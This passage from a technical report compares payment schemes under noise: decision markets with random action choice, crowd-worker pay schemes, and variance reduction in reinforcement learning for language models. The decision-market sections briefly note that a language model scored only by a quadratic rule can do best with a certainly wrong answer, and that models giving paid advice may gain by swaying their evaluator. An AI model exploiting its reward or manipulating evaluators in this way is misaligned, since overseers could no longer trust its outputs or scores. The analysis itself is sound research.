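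The experts don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero. The firm can set the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts. The proof treats each report separately, so an expert who can report several times may still gain by misleading the others first and correcting the forecast later, as in an ordinary prediction market. Schemes that check a worker's answers at random use the same division by a probability, as does model training, where the factor 1/φ is an importance weight.

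### The price in noise

Suppose a forecast is certain to score 0.5 if the firm takes the action. If the firm takes it 1% of the time, the expert receives 50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The average reward is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.01 × 50² − 0.5², or 24.75. For a fixed score s and a probability φ that the firm takes the action, the variance is s²(1 − φ)/φ.

| Chance of the action | Payment if taken | Average | Variance |
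|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 24.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 249.75 |

An expert would need 100 decisions to estimate the average payment with a standard error of 0.05 if the action has a 50% chance of being picked, and 9,900 if it has a 1% chance.

Uncertainty about the outcome adds more noise. The honest solar expert earns nothing 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, she gains $333 if solar makes a loss and owes $333 if it makes a profit. The standard deviation of her payment is $105, compared with $31 if the firm always tested the solar forecast. If the firm paid for the full score instead of the improvement, the standard deviation would be $239 for the solar forecast alone. Subtracting the previous forecast's score reduces the noise, as the side payment does for an ordinary scoring rule.

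Chen and colleagues assume that experts are risk-neutral. For a risk-averse expert, the noise can bring back the incentive to mislead, because its size depends on what she reports. Suppose her risk aversion θ is 0.02 per dollar, as in the earlier scoring-rule examples. The honest solar report is then as bad for her as a certain loss of $165. If she lowers the solar forecast only to 50%, solar still looks better than wind, so the firm tests it 90% of the time and the payments are much smaller. That report is as good for her as a certain gain of about $5. She therefore prefers the false report, which leads the firm to make the worse investment 90% of the time.

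### Sometimes taking the worse action

The scheme also leads the firm to make some bad decisions, and Chen and colleagues show how the firm's budget limits how rare these can be. For each action, the firm finds the most it might owe the experts before dividing by φ. Dividing that amount by the budget gives the lowest probability the firm can afford to give that action. Any remaining probability goes to the action it prefers.

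Suppose a firm is choosing between two marketing campaigns, and a success is worth $100,000. The market's estimate of the chance of success starts at 50% for each campaign and ends at 90% for the first and 60% for the second. With payments of $100 times the quadratic score, the experts' combined improvement is worth $9 if the firm runs the second campaign and it succeeds.

| Budget for paying experts | Chance of running the second campaign | Average loss from worse decisions | Most the experts could owe |
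|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10% | $3,000 | $110 |
| $900 | 1% | $300 | $1,100 |

If the final forecasts are right, the experts receive $17 on average with either budget. The larger budget saves the firm $2,700 in losses from bad decisions, but the firm and the experts must be able to cover much larger payments. These payments grow without limit as the chance of picking the second campaign approaches zero.

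The firm must also be willing to act on the draw. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would knowingly hire the slower developer, which they call "simply not credible behavior". If experts expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they have the same incentives as in the original market, where forecasts for the less attractive action go untested.

Dividing by φ corrects for an expert's influence over which action the firm takes, but not for influence over how someone judges the result. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) considers this second problem for language models that give paid advice or evaluate it. Higher payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, but not the gain from swaying the evaluator, which grows in proportion to the payments.

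### The same average with different noise

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design a version in which traders buy shares instead of reporting probabilities. Each share is tied to an action and an outcome. It pays $1/φ if the firm takes that action and that outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. Traders pay for all their shares in advance, including those for actions the firm doesn't take. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader who moves the forecasts by a given amount has the same expected payoff as under the scaled scoring rule.

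The actual payoffs differ by a "lottery", which costs I and returns I/φ with probability φ, so it adds nothing to the average. A trader can take on more of this lottery without changing the forecast by buying a bundle with an equal number of shares in every outcome of an action, or take on less by selling one. In the example with a certain score of 0.5 and a 1% chance of being paid, an expert could sell a bundle for 0.5 that pays the buyer 50 if the firm takes the action. She would keep 0.5 for certain, and the buyer would bear all the noise.

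In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, the payments follow the logarithmic rule and a trader starts with forecasts that give each of two actions a 50% chance of success. The trader changes the forecasts to 88% for the first action and 27% for the second. The table gives the results when the trader believes these new forecasts and the firm takes the second action 1% of the time.

| Version | Trader's average gain | Standard deviation | Trader's worst loss | Organiser's worst loss |
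|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled score | $0.44 | $4.6 | $62 | $38 |
| Trader only buys shares | $0.44 | $8.4 | $2.05 | $98 |
| Trader only sells shares | $0.44 | $5.2 | $99 | $0.95 |

A trader who only buys shares can't lose more than their price, but has the most variable payoff of the three, so limiting the worst loss doesn't necessarily reduce the noise. The organiser's possible loss has no limit known in advance, because traders may buy any number of shares in an unlikely action. No combination of bundles can reduce the standard deviation of the trader's payoff below about $4.5, because bundles offset only the randomness in which action the firm takes, not the randomness in the outcome.

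Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on part of the risk by trading in bundles. The firm could then pick the worse action less often while keeping its possible loss predictable. The insurers would probably charge for this, so the lottery would no longer be free on average.

### Steadier schemes and what they give up

A firm that always takes the action with the best forecast avoids both the scaling and the deliberate mistakes, but experts may then mislead it. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert only which action to take, and paying that expert a percentage of the realised profit. A risk-neutral expert then wants the same thing as a firm that maximises expected profit, so the firm can follow the advice every time.

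Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, characterise the payment schemes that reward an expert for recommending the best action and honestly stating its expected value. In a simple version, the expert recommends an action and reports an expected value m, which must be positive. If the project turns out to be worth y, the payment is

my − m²/2

This amounts to buying m shares in the project at a price that rises steadily from 0 to m. If the true expected value is μ, the average payment is mμ − m²/2, which reaches its maximum of μ²/2 when m equals μ. The expert therefore has a reason to report the expected value honestly and to recommend the action with the highest expected value.

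Suppose the energy firm counts a profit as 1 and a loss as 0, and pays $100 times this amount. Recommending wind and reporting 0.4 earns the expert $32 if the project makes a profit and costs her $8 if it makes a loss, for an average of $8. Recommending solar and reporting 0.33 earns $5.56 on average. These payments are far smaller than the $333 that the solar expert could win or lose under random choice. But they still depend on how the project turns out, so a very risk-averse expert might recommend a safer project with a lower expected value.

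The firm learns nothing about the actions that the expert doesn't recommend. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that even for the recommended action, the scheme can't reward honesty about anything other than the expected value. For example, it can't reward honesty about how widely profits might vary. If it did, experts would prefer predictable actions to good ones, just as a language model rewarded only by the quadratic score can do best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

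The scheme extends to several experts, with further restrictions. No expert may profit from the project's failure, which rules out betting against it. The firm also can't pay experts in proportion to how much they change its beliefs. It may have to pay some experts whose information turns out to be useless, whereas a decision market pays nothing to an expert who doesn't change the forecasts.

Random choice therefore makes the most sense when a firm wants forecasts for every action from many experts and mistakes do little harm. When one expert can advise on a single expensive decision, giving that expert a share in the result is usually better. The firm gets less information, but it doesn't have to risk taking an action it knows to be worse.

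### What experiments have found

Few experiments have tested decision markets with people. *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) describes two earlier ones. In a 2016 laboratory study, Forsell compared decision markets that chose at random with ones that always took the action with the best forecast. Both were less accurate than an ordinary prediction market, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. In an experiment that Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2017, participants manipulated the forecasts when they traded alone, but not when there was a second trader, who made manipulation riskier.

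ElKashef's experiment had 96 participants in Auckland, who traded in groups of four on whether each of two urns was mostly red or mostly blue. Each person saw one ball from one urn. Under the first rule, the computer revealed both urns and paid $1 for each correct share. Under the second, it revealed only the urn with the higher market probability of being red. Under the third, it revealed that urn 75% of the time, paying $1.33 per correct share, and the other urn 25% of the time, paying $4.

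Prices moved in the right direction but not far enough. When both balls drawn from an urn were red, the correct probability that the urn was mostly red was 94%, but final prices were around 80%. When both were blue, the correct probability was 6%, but final prices were around 25%. ElKashef concludes that decision markets combine private information, and that how well they do so depends on whether the decision rule makes honesty the best choice.

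But the random rule in this experiment added relatively little noise. A share that is certain to be correct if the computer reveals its urn had a 25% chance of paying $4, which gives a variance of 3. If the chance were 1%, the share would pay $100 and the variance would be 99. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about markets that take bad actions as rarely as most firms would want.

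In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), software agents with different information learned to trade in a decision market with a random rule. The market could find the best decisions without the agents sharing their information directly. Such agents can practise for many more rounds than people can, so noisy payments hinder their learning less.

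## Paying crowd workers whose answers cannot all be checked

A *requester*, someone who posts small jobs on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, may want labels for thousands of images but know the right label for only a few. A flat fee per label rewards workers for rushing. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) cites a study in which 46% of Mechanical Turk workers failed at least one validity check, twice the share among students.

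The requester can hide a few questions with known answers among the rest and base pay on those. Workers can't tell which questions count, so they have a reason to take care with all of them. The requester can also divide each payment by the chance of checking that answer, as in a decision market that picks actions at random.

The other remedy, *peer prediction*, needs no known answers. It pays each worker according to how their answers relate to other workers' answers, under a rule that makes honest answers an equilibrium.

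### Paying for agreement

Paying two workers when they give the same answer, which researchers call *output agreement*, can reward lying. Suppose workers rate restaurants as good or bad, and 80% of their impressions are good. A worker with a bad impression thinks there is a 40% chance that another worker shares it. If a match pays $1 and the other worker is honest, she expects 40 cents for answering "bad" and 60 cents for answering "good". Workers can also earn $1 every time if they all answer "good", but average only 76 cents if they are all honest.

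The *peer truth serum*, developed by Boi Faltings and colleagues, divides the payment by how common the answer is. A match on "good" now pays $1.25 and a match on "bad" pays $5. The worker with the bad impression expects $2 for "bad" and 75 cents for "good". A worker with a good impression, who thinks another worker has an 85% chance of sharing it, expects $1.06 for "good" and 75 cents for "bad". Each expects to earn more by answering honestly, which holds as long as having an impression raises the chance that others share it by a larger factor than it raises the chance of any other impression.

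The correction makes pay noisier because more of it comes from rare matches. If everyone is honest and both schemes pay the same on average, payments have three times as much variance under the peer truth serum as under output agreement.

Another approach subtracts the agreement that would have happened anyway. A worker gains a point if her answer matches another worker's answer about the same restaurant, and loses a point if it matches that worker's answer about a different one. Honest workers match 76% of the time on the same restaurant and 68% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.08 points. If everyone always answers "good", both figures are 100% and the average is zero. But the standard deviation of an honest worker's score is 0.56 points, seven times the average. Estimating that average with a standard error half its size would take 196 independent comparisons.

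### Does pay track the quality of the work?

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that an honest equilibrium isn't enough. A student who deserves a B would object to a lottery between an A and an F, even if the average were right. They define *measurement integrity* as how well the rewards people actually receive measure the quality of their reports. Their test case is peer grading, where students earn credit for grading well.

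They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. A grader's impression of a submission depended on its true score, the grader's personal bias and a random error that was smaller for graders who put in more effort. They ran 50 semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15, with everyone reporting honestly. They compared each student's credit with the squared distance between the student's grades and the true scores.

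A simple rule with no protection against lying performed best. It gives credit according to how close a grade is to the average of all four grades for the same submission. As assignments accumulated, this credit became almost perfectly correlated with grading quality. Most peer-prediction schemes did worse, and many did worse than even output agreement. The main exceptions were two schemes that statistically modeled each grader's bias and reliability. One of the two ranked graders well but occasionally gave someone hugely negative credit, so the size of the credit was a poor measure of how much better one grader was than another.

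Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the comparison on nearly 11,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, treating the grades the course finally awarded as the true scores. The results were noisier, but the same five schemes did best on average: output agreement, the two model-based schemes, and two versions of the rule that rewards closeness to the consensus.

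To test resistance to strategic reporting, they simulated classes of 100 in which 10 to 90 students followed a strategy such as giving every submission a 10. They then switched one honest student to the same strategy and recorded the change in that student's rank. With the real grades, they changed one student's reports at a time.

| Scheme | Tracks the quality of honest grading | Resists strategic grading |
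|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the consensus | Best | Poorly |
| Output agreement | Fairly well | Poorly |
| Peer truth serum | Poorly | Well, on the real grades |
| Best model-based scheme | Fairly well | Well |

Hedging, which meant moving each grade halfway towards the class average, worked especially well against the consensus rule. A grader maximises credit under that rule by predicting the consensus, and someone with a noisy impression predicts it better by moving the grade towards the average. A hedged grade may also be closer to the true score. But if everyone hedges, strong and weak submissions get similar grades.

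The steadiest measure of quality was therefore also one of the easiest to exploit. The best model-based scheme came closest to being both steady and hard to exploit. It estimates each grader's habits, then gives more credit for pairs of grades that are much more likely on the same submission than on different ones. In the simulations, switching to strategic grading under this scheme hardly ever improved a student's average rank. The scheme requires a reasonable model of how people grade, which a requester with an unfamiliar task may not have.

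### Turning a score into pay

Zhang and Schoenebeck split the design of a payment scheme into two steps. First, a *performance measurement*, such as accuracy on hidden questions or peer prediction, gives each worker a noisy score. Second, a *payment function* turns the score into money. A linear function multiplies every score by the same amount and adds a constant, so if honesty gives the highest average score, it also gives the highest average pay.

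Linear pay can be very expensive when payments can't be negative. In an example from Zhang and Schoenebeck, full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average of 10 points, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9 points. The last tenth of the effort costs $1 and adds 0.1 points, so the requester has to pay $10 a point to make full effort worthwhile. Average pay is then $100, ten times the cost of the effort. Deducting a flat $90 from everyone would bring the average down to $10 without changing the incentive, but an unlucky worker could score zero and owe $90.

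When payments can't be negative (limited liability), average pay under a linear scheme is at least the price per point times the gap between the average score and the lowest possible score. Very low scores therefore make the scheme expensive, even if they are rare and workers don't mind risk. If scores have no lower limit, no linear scheme with a fixed constant can keep payments from going negative.

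A tournament avoids this cost because it pays by rank, so a terrible score earns no less than any other last-place score. Suppose two workers from the example compete for one prize, and their scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A worker who drops to 90% effort lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 48.6%. A prize of $71 is enough to outweigh the $1 she saves, so average pay is about $35 per worker instead of $100. If the standard deviation is 1, average pay is about $18. The prize needed depends on the *sensitivity* of the score, which is how fast its average rises with effort, divided by its standard deviation.

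The prizes also have to cover the workers' costs. Zhang and Schoenebeck describe a contest in which an $80 prize leads ten workers to put in $10 of effort each, so each loses $2 on average. A larger single prize would change how hard they work, but the requester can instead divide $100 among several of the top workers, which covers their costs while keeping effort at the intended level. If workers particularly dislike losses, the cheapest scheme pays nothing to those at the bottom, the cost of the effort to those in the middle, and a bonus to the winner.

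To estimate the savings, Zhang and Schoenebeck took workers' error rates from two real datasets, one of chemical compound ratings and one of tweet sentiment labels. They simulated about 50 workers who each answered 100 of 1,000 questions. Over a wide range of effort levels, the tournament cost little more than the workers' effort. Linear pay cost far more, and for scores with no lower limit it cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as the effort.

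But tournaments can reward dishonesty, as forecasting contests do. A lie that lowers a worker's average score may still improve her chance of finishing first if it makes her score more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck add random noise to everyone's score before ranking the workers. With enough noise, the extra variability matters little, but the lower average still reduces the liar's chance of winning. They prove that this makes honesty the best strategy in a winner-take-all tournament if scores are normally distributed and every lie lowers the liar's average score.

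The added noise makes the score less sensitive to effort, so the prizes may have to be larger. Zhang and Schoenebeck report that noise with five times the standard deviation of the original scores is enough in many cases. That much noise would divide the sensitivity by 5.1. In the two-worker example with a standard deviation of 1, it would raise average pay from $18 to $90, which removes most of the saving over linear pay. Most of the scoring methods they simulated needed less noise, and the savings they estimated already include the cost of the noise. However, they tested only a limited set of lies.

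Their comparison of scoring methods gave results similar to those for peer grading. When other workers put in a lot of effort, output agreement was the most sensitive peer-prediction score, even though it can reward lying. When other workers put in little effort, hidden questions worked better, because careless answers are a poor standard to compare against.

### Double or nothing

Workers often guess when they don't know an answer. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, let them choose "I'm not sure" instead. The requester sets a threshold T and wants workers to answer only if they are more than T confident. The scheme must also satisfy their "no free lunch" condition, which says that a worker who attempts any hidden questions and gets all of the attempted ones wrong must receive the minimum payment, which is zero in what follows.

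These two requirements leave only one possible scheme. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever happens on the other hidden questions, it follows that

T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong = pay if skipped

Suppose a worker gets one hidden question wrong and skips the rest. By the no-free-lunch condition, her payment is zero. Now suppose she also answers one of the skipped questions. The right-hand side of the equation is zero and payments can't be negative, so she must earn zero whether this answer is right or wrong. Repeating the argument for each remaining question shows that a single wrong answer reduces the whole payment to zero, however many others are right.

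If there are no wrong answers, the equation reduces to

pay if right = pay if skipped / T

Each right answer therefore multiplies the payment by 1/T, and skipping leaves it unchanged. With a threshold T of 50%, each right answer doubles the payment. The proof assumes that workers maximise their average pay and that their confidence in one answer is independent of their confidence in the others.

Suppose the payment starts at 10 cents, there are three hidden questions, and a worker answers each one correctly with 80% probability. She has a 51.2% chance (0.8³) of getting all three right, which earns her 80 cents, eight times the starting payment. Otherwise she earns nothing. Her average payment is 41 cents, with a standard deviation of 40 cents.

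An additive scheme with the same maximum would pay 26.7 cents for each right answer, 13.3 cents for each skipped question and nothing for a wrong answer. It also makes answering worthwhile only when the worker is more than 50% confident, but it breaks the no-free-lunch condition, because a worker who skips some questions and gets all the others wrong still earns money.

| Behaviour on three two-option questions | Multiplicative: average (standard deviation) | Additive: average (standard deviation) |
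|---|---|---|
| Answers all with 80% accuracy | 41 cents (40) | 64 cents (18) |
| Guesses every answer | 10 cents (26) | 40 cents (23) |
| Skips every question | 10 cents (0) | 40 cents (0) |

The multiplicative scheme wastes less money on guessers. Shah and Zhou prove that no other scheme that rewards workers for answering and skipping as intended pays guessers less. But it makes a careful worker's pay noisier. If both schemes paid her the same on average, her payments would have 11 times the variance under the multiplicative one. Her pay also distinguishes her from a guesser less reliably. Getting the standard error down to half the gap between their average payments takes ten such jobs from each of them under the multiplicative scheme and seven under the additive one.

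Checking more answers usually makes pay steadier, as it did for the photograph labels. Here it makes pay noisier relative to its average for a worker who answers every question with a fixed accuracy, although Shah and Zhou expect it to make pay steadier. With eight hidden questions, the worker who is right 80% of the time has a 17% chance of earning anything, and the standard deviation of her pay is 2.2 times its average.

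Shah and Zhou consider risk aversion a minor problem because workers do tens or hundreds of small jobs a day. Over 100 independent jobs like the one with three hidden questions, the standard error of the 41-cent average is only 4 cents. They also give a version for risk-averse workers, but it requires the requester to know how much each worker values different amounts of money, which is also the obstacle to adjusting scoring rules for risk-averse forecasters.

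### Trials with workers

Shah and Zhou tested their scheme on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, including recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing audio clips. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed bonus for each right answer to a hidden question, and another 35 worked under the multiplicative scheme. A third group of 35 could also state different levels of confidence. In the bridge task, the fixed bonus was 5 cents for each of three hidden questions. The multiplicative bonus started at 5.9 cents, grew by half with every right answer and fell to zero after any wrong one.

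Workers under the multiplicative schemes made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. Because skipping left the requester with fewer answers, Shah and Zhou also compared the schemes after combining the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote. In most comparisons, the multiplicative scheme still led to fewer errors than the fixed bonus, often cutting them by half or more.

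However, the workers on the fixed bonus could not skip questions, so the improvement may have come from the "I'm not sure" option rather than the form of the pay. A fairer comparison would have used the additive scheme with a payment for skipping. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to affect the results much, because workers were exposed to each scheme only briefly.

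Horton and Shaw's *Epistemic Crowdsourcing* lists 14 ways to motivate workers, including rewards for accuracy, penalties for disagreeing with others, appeals to do the right thing and bets on one's own accuracy. It concludes that incentives work better than motivational appeals. Its analysis of 1,233 observations compares groups of these schemes on one outcome, scored from 0 to 1, with a reference group that averaged 0.46. Financial incentives raised this score by 0.32, bets by 0.33 and competition for status by 0.34. Telling workers that someone would review their answers, or that they should do the right thing, raised it by 0.25. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence intervals for financial incentives and for these messages overlap. Bets expose workers to more risk than ordinary rewards, but these results show no sign that this hurt their work.

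Fan, Gadiraju and Checco (2020) tested the opposite approach in *CrowdCO-OP*, making pay steadier. Crowd workers normally earn a set amount per job, so their hourly earnings fall when a requester unfairly rejects their work or a job takes longer than expected. Under the new scheme, a group pools its members' earnings and divides them in proportion to hours worked, so everyone gets the same hourly wage.

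Pooling spreads the risk but can reward slow work. Suppose ten people each complete $5 of jobs in an hour. If one of them takes two hours over the same jobs, the pool is still $50 but is split over 11 hours of work, so the slow worker receives $9.09 and the others receive $4.55 each.

Fan and colleagues compared pooled pay with ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk, with the reward for each job either visible or hidden. In a fifth condition, pool members could also see how the others were doing. Pooling had no detectable effect on the quality or efficiency of the work. Few workers were slow, and the researchers saw no free-riding. Workers also said they would like to join such groups. These results suggest that steadier pay need not make work worse, at least over a short trial, but they don't show what would happen once workers had time to learn that they could gain by working slowly.

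In *Quality Expectation-Variance Tradeoffs in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Gao, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) studied how much the quality of the best entry varies between contests, which is a risk for the requester. This is different from the variance in a worker's pay, which can be very noisy even if the best entry is reliably good.

In their model, equally skilled authors choose how much effort to put in, and quality equals effort. The table gives the model's predictions for a total prize of $1, alongside results from Mechanical Turk, where authors wrote short tourism adverts for Nice. Each author received 60 cents for taking part, and each contest had 80 cents in prizes. An advert's measured quality was the share of 30 critics who raised their opinion of the adverts in general after reading it.

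| Contest | Predicted quality of the best entry: average (variance) | Measured quality of the best entry: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors, one prize | 0.67 (0.056) | 0.77 (0.011) |
| Four authors, one prize | 0.57 (0.073) | 0.86 (0.005) |
| Two pairs, one prize per pair | 0.40 (0.007) | 0.90 (0.002) |

The model predicted that the best entry from two pairs would be the most consistent but also the weakest. In the experiment, two pairs produced the highest average quality. Their variance was significantly lower than in the contest with two authors, but not significantly lower than in the contest with four authors and one prize.

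Two of these contests allow a rough comparison of noise in pay. In both, the requester chose the best of four adverts, each by a different author. One contest paid a single 80-cent prize, while the other put the authors in pairs and paid 40 cents to the winner of each pair. The average bonus was 20 cents in both, but the standard deviation was 35 cents with one prize and 20 cents with two. Adverts were better with the steadier bonus (p < 0.05), but authors in pairs also faced one rival instead of three and had twice the chance of winning.

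## Gradient estimates in reinforcement learning for language models

A language model can write far more answers than anyone could score, so reinforcement learning updates it from a small sample of them. The updates are therefore noisy even when every reward is exactly right.

Suppose a model with parameters θ writes output y with probability π(y), and y earns the reward R(y). The expected reward J is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all outputs, so its gradient is the sum of R(y)∇π(y). Because ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇ln π(y), this can be written as an average over the model's own outputs:

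∇J = E[R(y) ∇ln π(y)]

The vector ∇ln π(y), called the *score*, is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The method averages R(y)∇ln π(y) over sampled outputs, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

Suppose a model has only two outputs, A with reward 11 and B with reward 10, and one parameter θ sets the probability of A at p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is 1 − p for A and −p for B. If both outputs are equally likely, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of 5.5 and a sample of B gives −5. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient, because the expected reward is J = 10 + p and the slope of p is 0.25 here. But the variance is about 27.6, so it takes 1,764 samples to reduce the standard error to half the gradient.

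### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline b is a reference value that the method subtracts from every reward. This leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the sampled output y. The subtraction adds −E[b∇ln π(y)] to the average, which equals −b times the sum of ∇π(y) over all outputs. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

With a baseline of 10.5, a sample of A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a sample of B gives −0.5 × −0.5. Both equal 0.25, so the variance is zero and one sample gives the exact gradient. All the noise came from the reward level the two outputs share. The baseline removes it in the same way as the outcome-only side payment does in a scoring rule.

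A baseline can't remove noise in the rewards themselves. If the rewards scatter around 11 and 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the variance of the gradient estimate is 28.6 without the baseline and 1 with it. With the baseline, the same precision takes 64 samples.

The average reward is a common baseline, but it is not always the best one. When A's probability is 90%, the average reward is 10.9. Using that as the baseline gives a gradient estimate with a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.24, while a baseline of 10.1 reduces the standard deviation to zero. In general, the baseline with the lowest variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared norm of its score. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that score norms grow with response length, and that response length tends to correlate with reward. The average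 reward may therefore be far from the best baseline for a language model.

One way to estimate the average reward is to sample G answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. This *leave-one-out* baseline is unbiased. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method for training models to reason, uses the mean of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. This breaks the rule that b must not depend on the sampled output, but the only effect is to multiply the average update by (G − 1)/G, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

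For groups of two in the example, the leave-one-out estimate is 0.5 if the group contains both A and B, and zero if it contains the same output twice. Its average is 0.25 and its variance is 0.06, compared with a variance of 13.8 for two samples without a baseline.

### Learned value estimates

These baselines treat the whole answer as one action, so every word gets the same credit. An older approach trains a second model, the *value function* V, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. *Generalized advantage estimation*, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these predictions to estimate each step's *advantage*, or how much better the step was than the policy's average step at that point.

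If the only reward comes at the end, let δ be the change in V from one step to the next, with the actual reward replacing V after the last step. The estimated advantage of step t is

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the final reward minus V before the step. V is then only a baseline, so errors in it cause no bias. When λ is 0, the estimate is just the change in V over one step. It ignores luck in the rest of the answer, but any error in V goes straight into the estimate.

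Suppose one sentence raises the true chance of a correct answer from 50% to 70%, while the value function predicts 50% before the sentence and 60% after. The sentence's true advantage is 0.2. The table treats the rest of the answer as a single step.

| λ | Average estimate | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.210 |

The unbiased estimate is more accurate than the steady one when the method averages more than 21 attempts (0.21/0.01, by the break-even formula from the start of the report).

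A value function for a language model has to score unfinished answers, which is difficult. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *CoRPO* that the value function is often about as large as the model it helps to train. GRPO does without one, which saves computation and avoids the bias from inaccurate value estimates, but random variation in the rest of the answer then adds noise to the credit for each word.

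### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

After subtracting the group mean, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantages have the same variance for every question. Without the division, the variance would be 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0.01 for one it gets right 1% of the time. The division evens out the noise across questions but does not lower it for all of them.

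The price is a change in what the training maximises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with large groups, GRPO no longer climbs the success rate p but a transformed version of it:

2 arcsin √p

The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts five times as much on a very hard or very easy question as on one of medium difficulty. A model that can't improve on all questions at once may therefore end up with a different trade-off between them.

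In a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A gap of 0.01 from random variation in a judge's scores then causes as large an update as a real gap of 1. If the two answers are equally good, these updates cancel on average, but they still add noise.

The bias can be large when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers that should make training settle on a mixture of two answers. With groups of four, the calculated share of one answer is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended up at 0.695.

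For ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may have little effect. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 52.6%. Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and a division by answer length, reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Its advantage over standard GRPO is about the size of the difference between its two runs.

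Dropping the division by the standard deviation does not make each individual advantage accurate. Groups with identical rewards produce no update, so only groups with both right and wrong answers contribute. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, every such mixed group of eight has a success rate of at least 12.5%, and a right answer gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.99. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. The bias arises from looking only at mixed groups, however. Over all groups, including those with no update, the estimate without division is correct apart from the factor (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size.

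### Weights for text from another version of the model

The derivation assumes that the current model wrote the sampled outputs. In practice, systems often generate text with an older version while training continues, or use each batch for several updates. The software that generates text can also give slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Importance weights restore the correct average by multiplying each output's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it.

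For a long answer, this weight is the product of one ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). If each ratio is independently equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, a single ratio has a variance of 0.01, but the product over T tokens has a variance of 1.01^T − 1. This is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. A few answers with huge weights then dominate the average. By a standard rule of thumb, 21,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each carry about as much information as one answer from the current model.

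As *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) explains, practical systems therefore usually give each token only its own ratio. The variance no longer grows exponentially with length, but the estimate becomes biased. The ratio corrects the choice of each token and leaves the text around it as the older model wrote it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that the resulting error in the objective is at most

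A × T² × κ

where A is the largest possible advantage and κ measures how far the two models' predictions for a single token differ. If A is 1 and κ is one millionth, the limit is 0.01 for 100 tokens and 1 for 1,000. For a reward between 0 and 1, a limit of 1 guarantees nothing. Han and Hu add that an update of this kind is only sure to improve on the model that wrote the text, so it could still make the current model worse.

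*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the T-th root of their product for an answer of T tokens. *EPIC* (2026) notes that this is more numerically stable but gives every token in an answer the same weight.

Many methods also cap or clip the weights. Suppose the older model produced output A from the earlier example 10% of the time, and the current model produces it 50% of the time. The correct weights are 5 for A and 0.56 for B, and the true gradient is 0.25.

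| Weights | Baseline | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0.25 | 82.5 |
| Capped at 2 | None | −1.40 | 17.1 |
| Full | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.111 |
| Capped at 2 | 10.5 | 0.175 | 0.012 |

With the baseline, the cap cuts the variance by almost 90% and makes the average update 30% too small. The capped version has the lower squared error for up to 17 samples. Without the baseline, the cap reverses the direction of the update, so training would make the worse output more likely.

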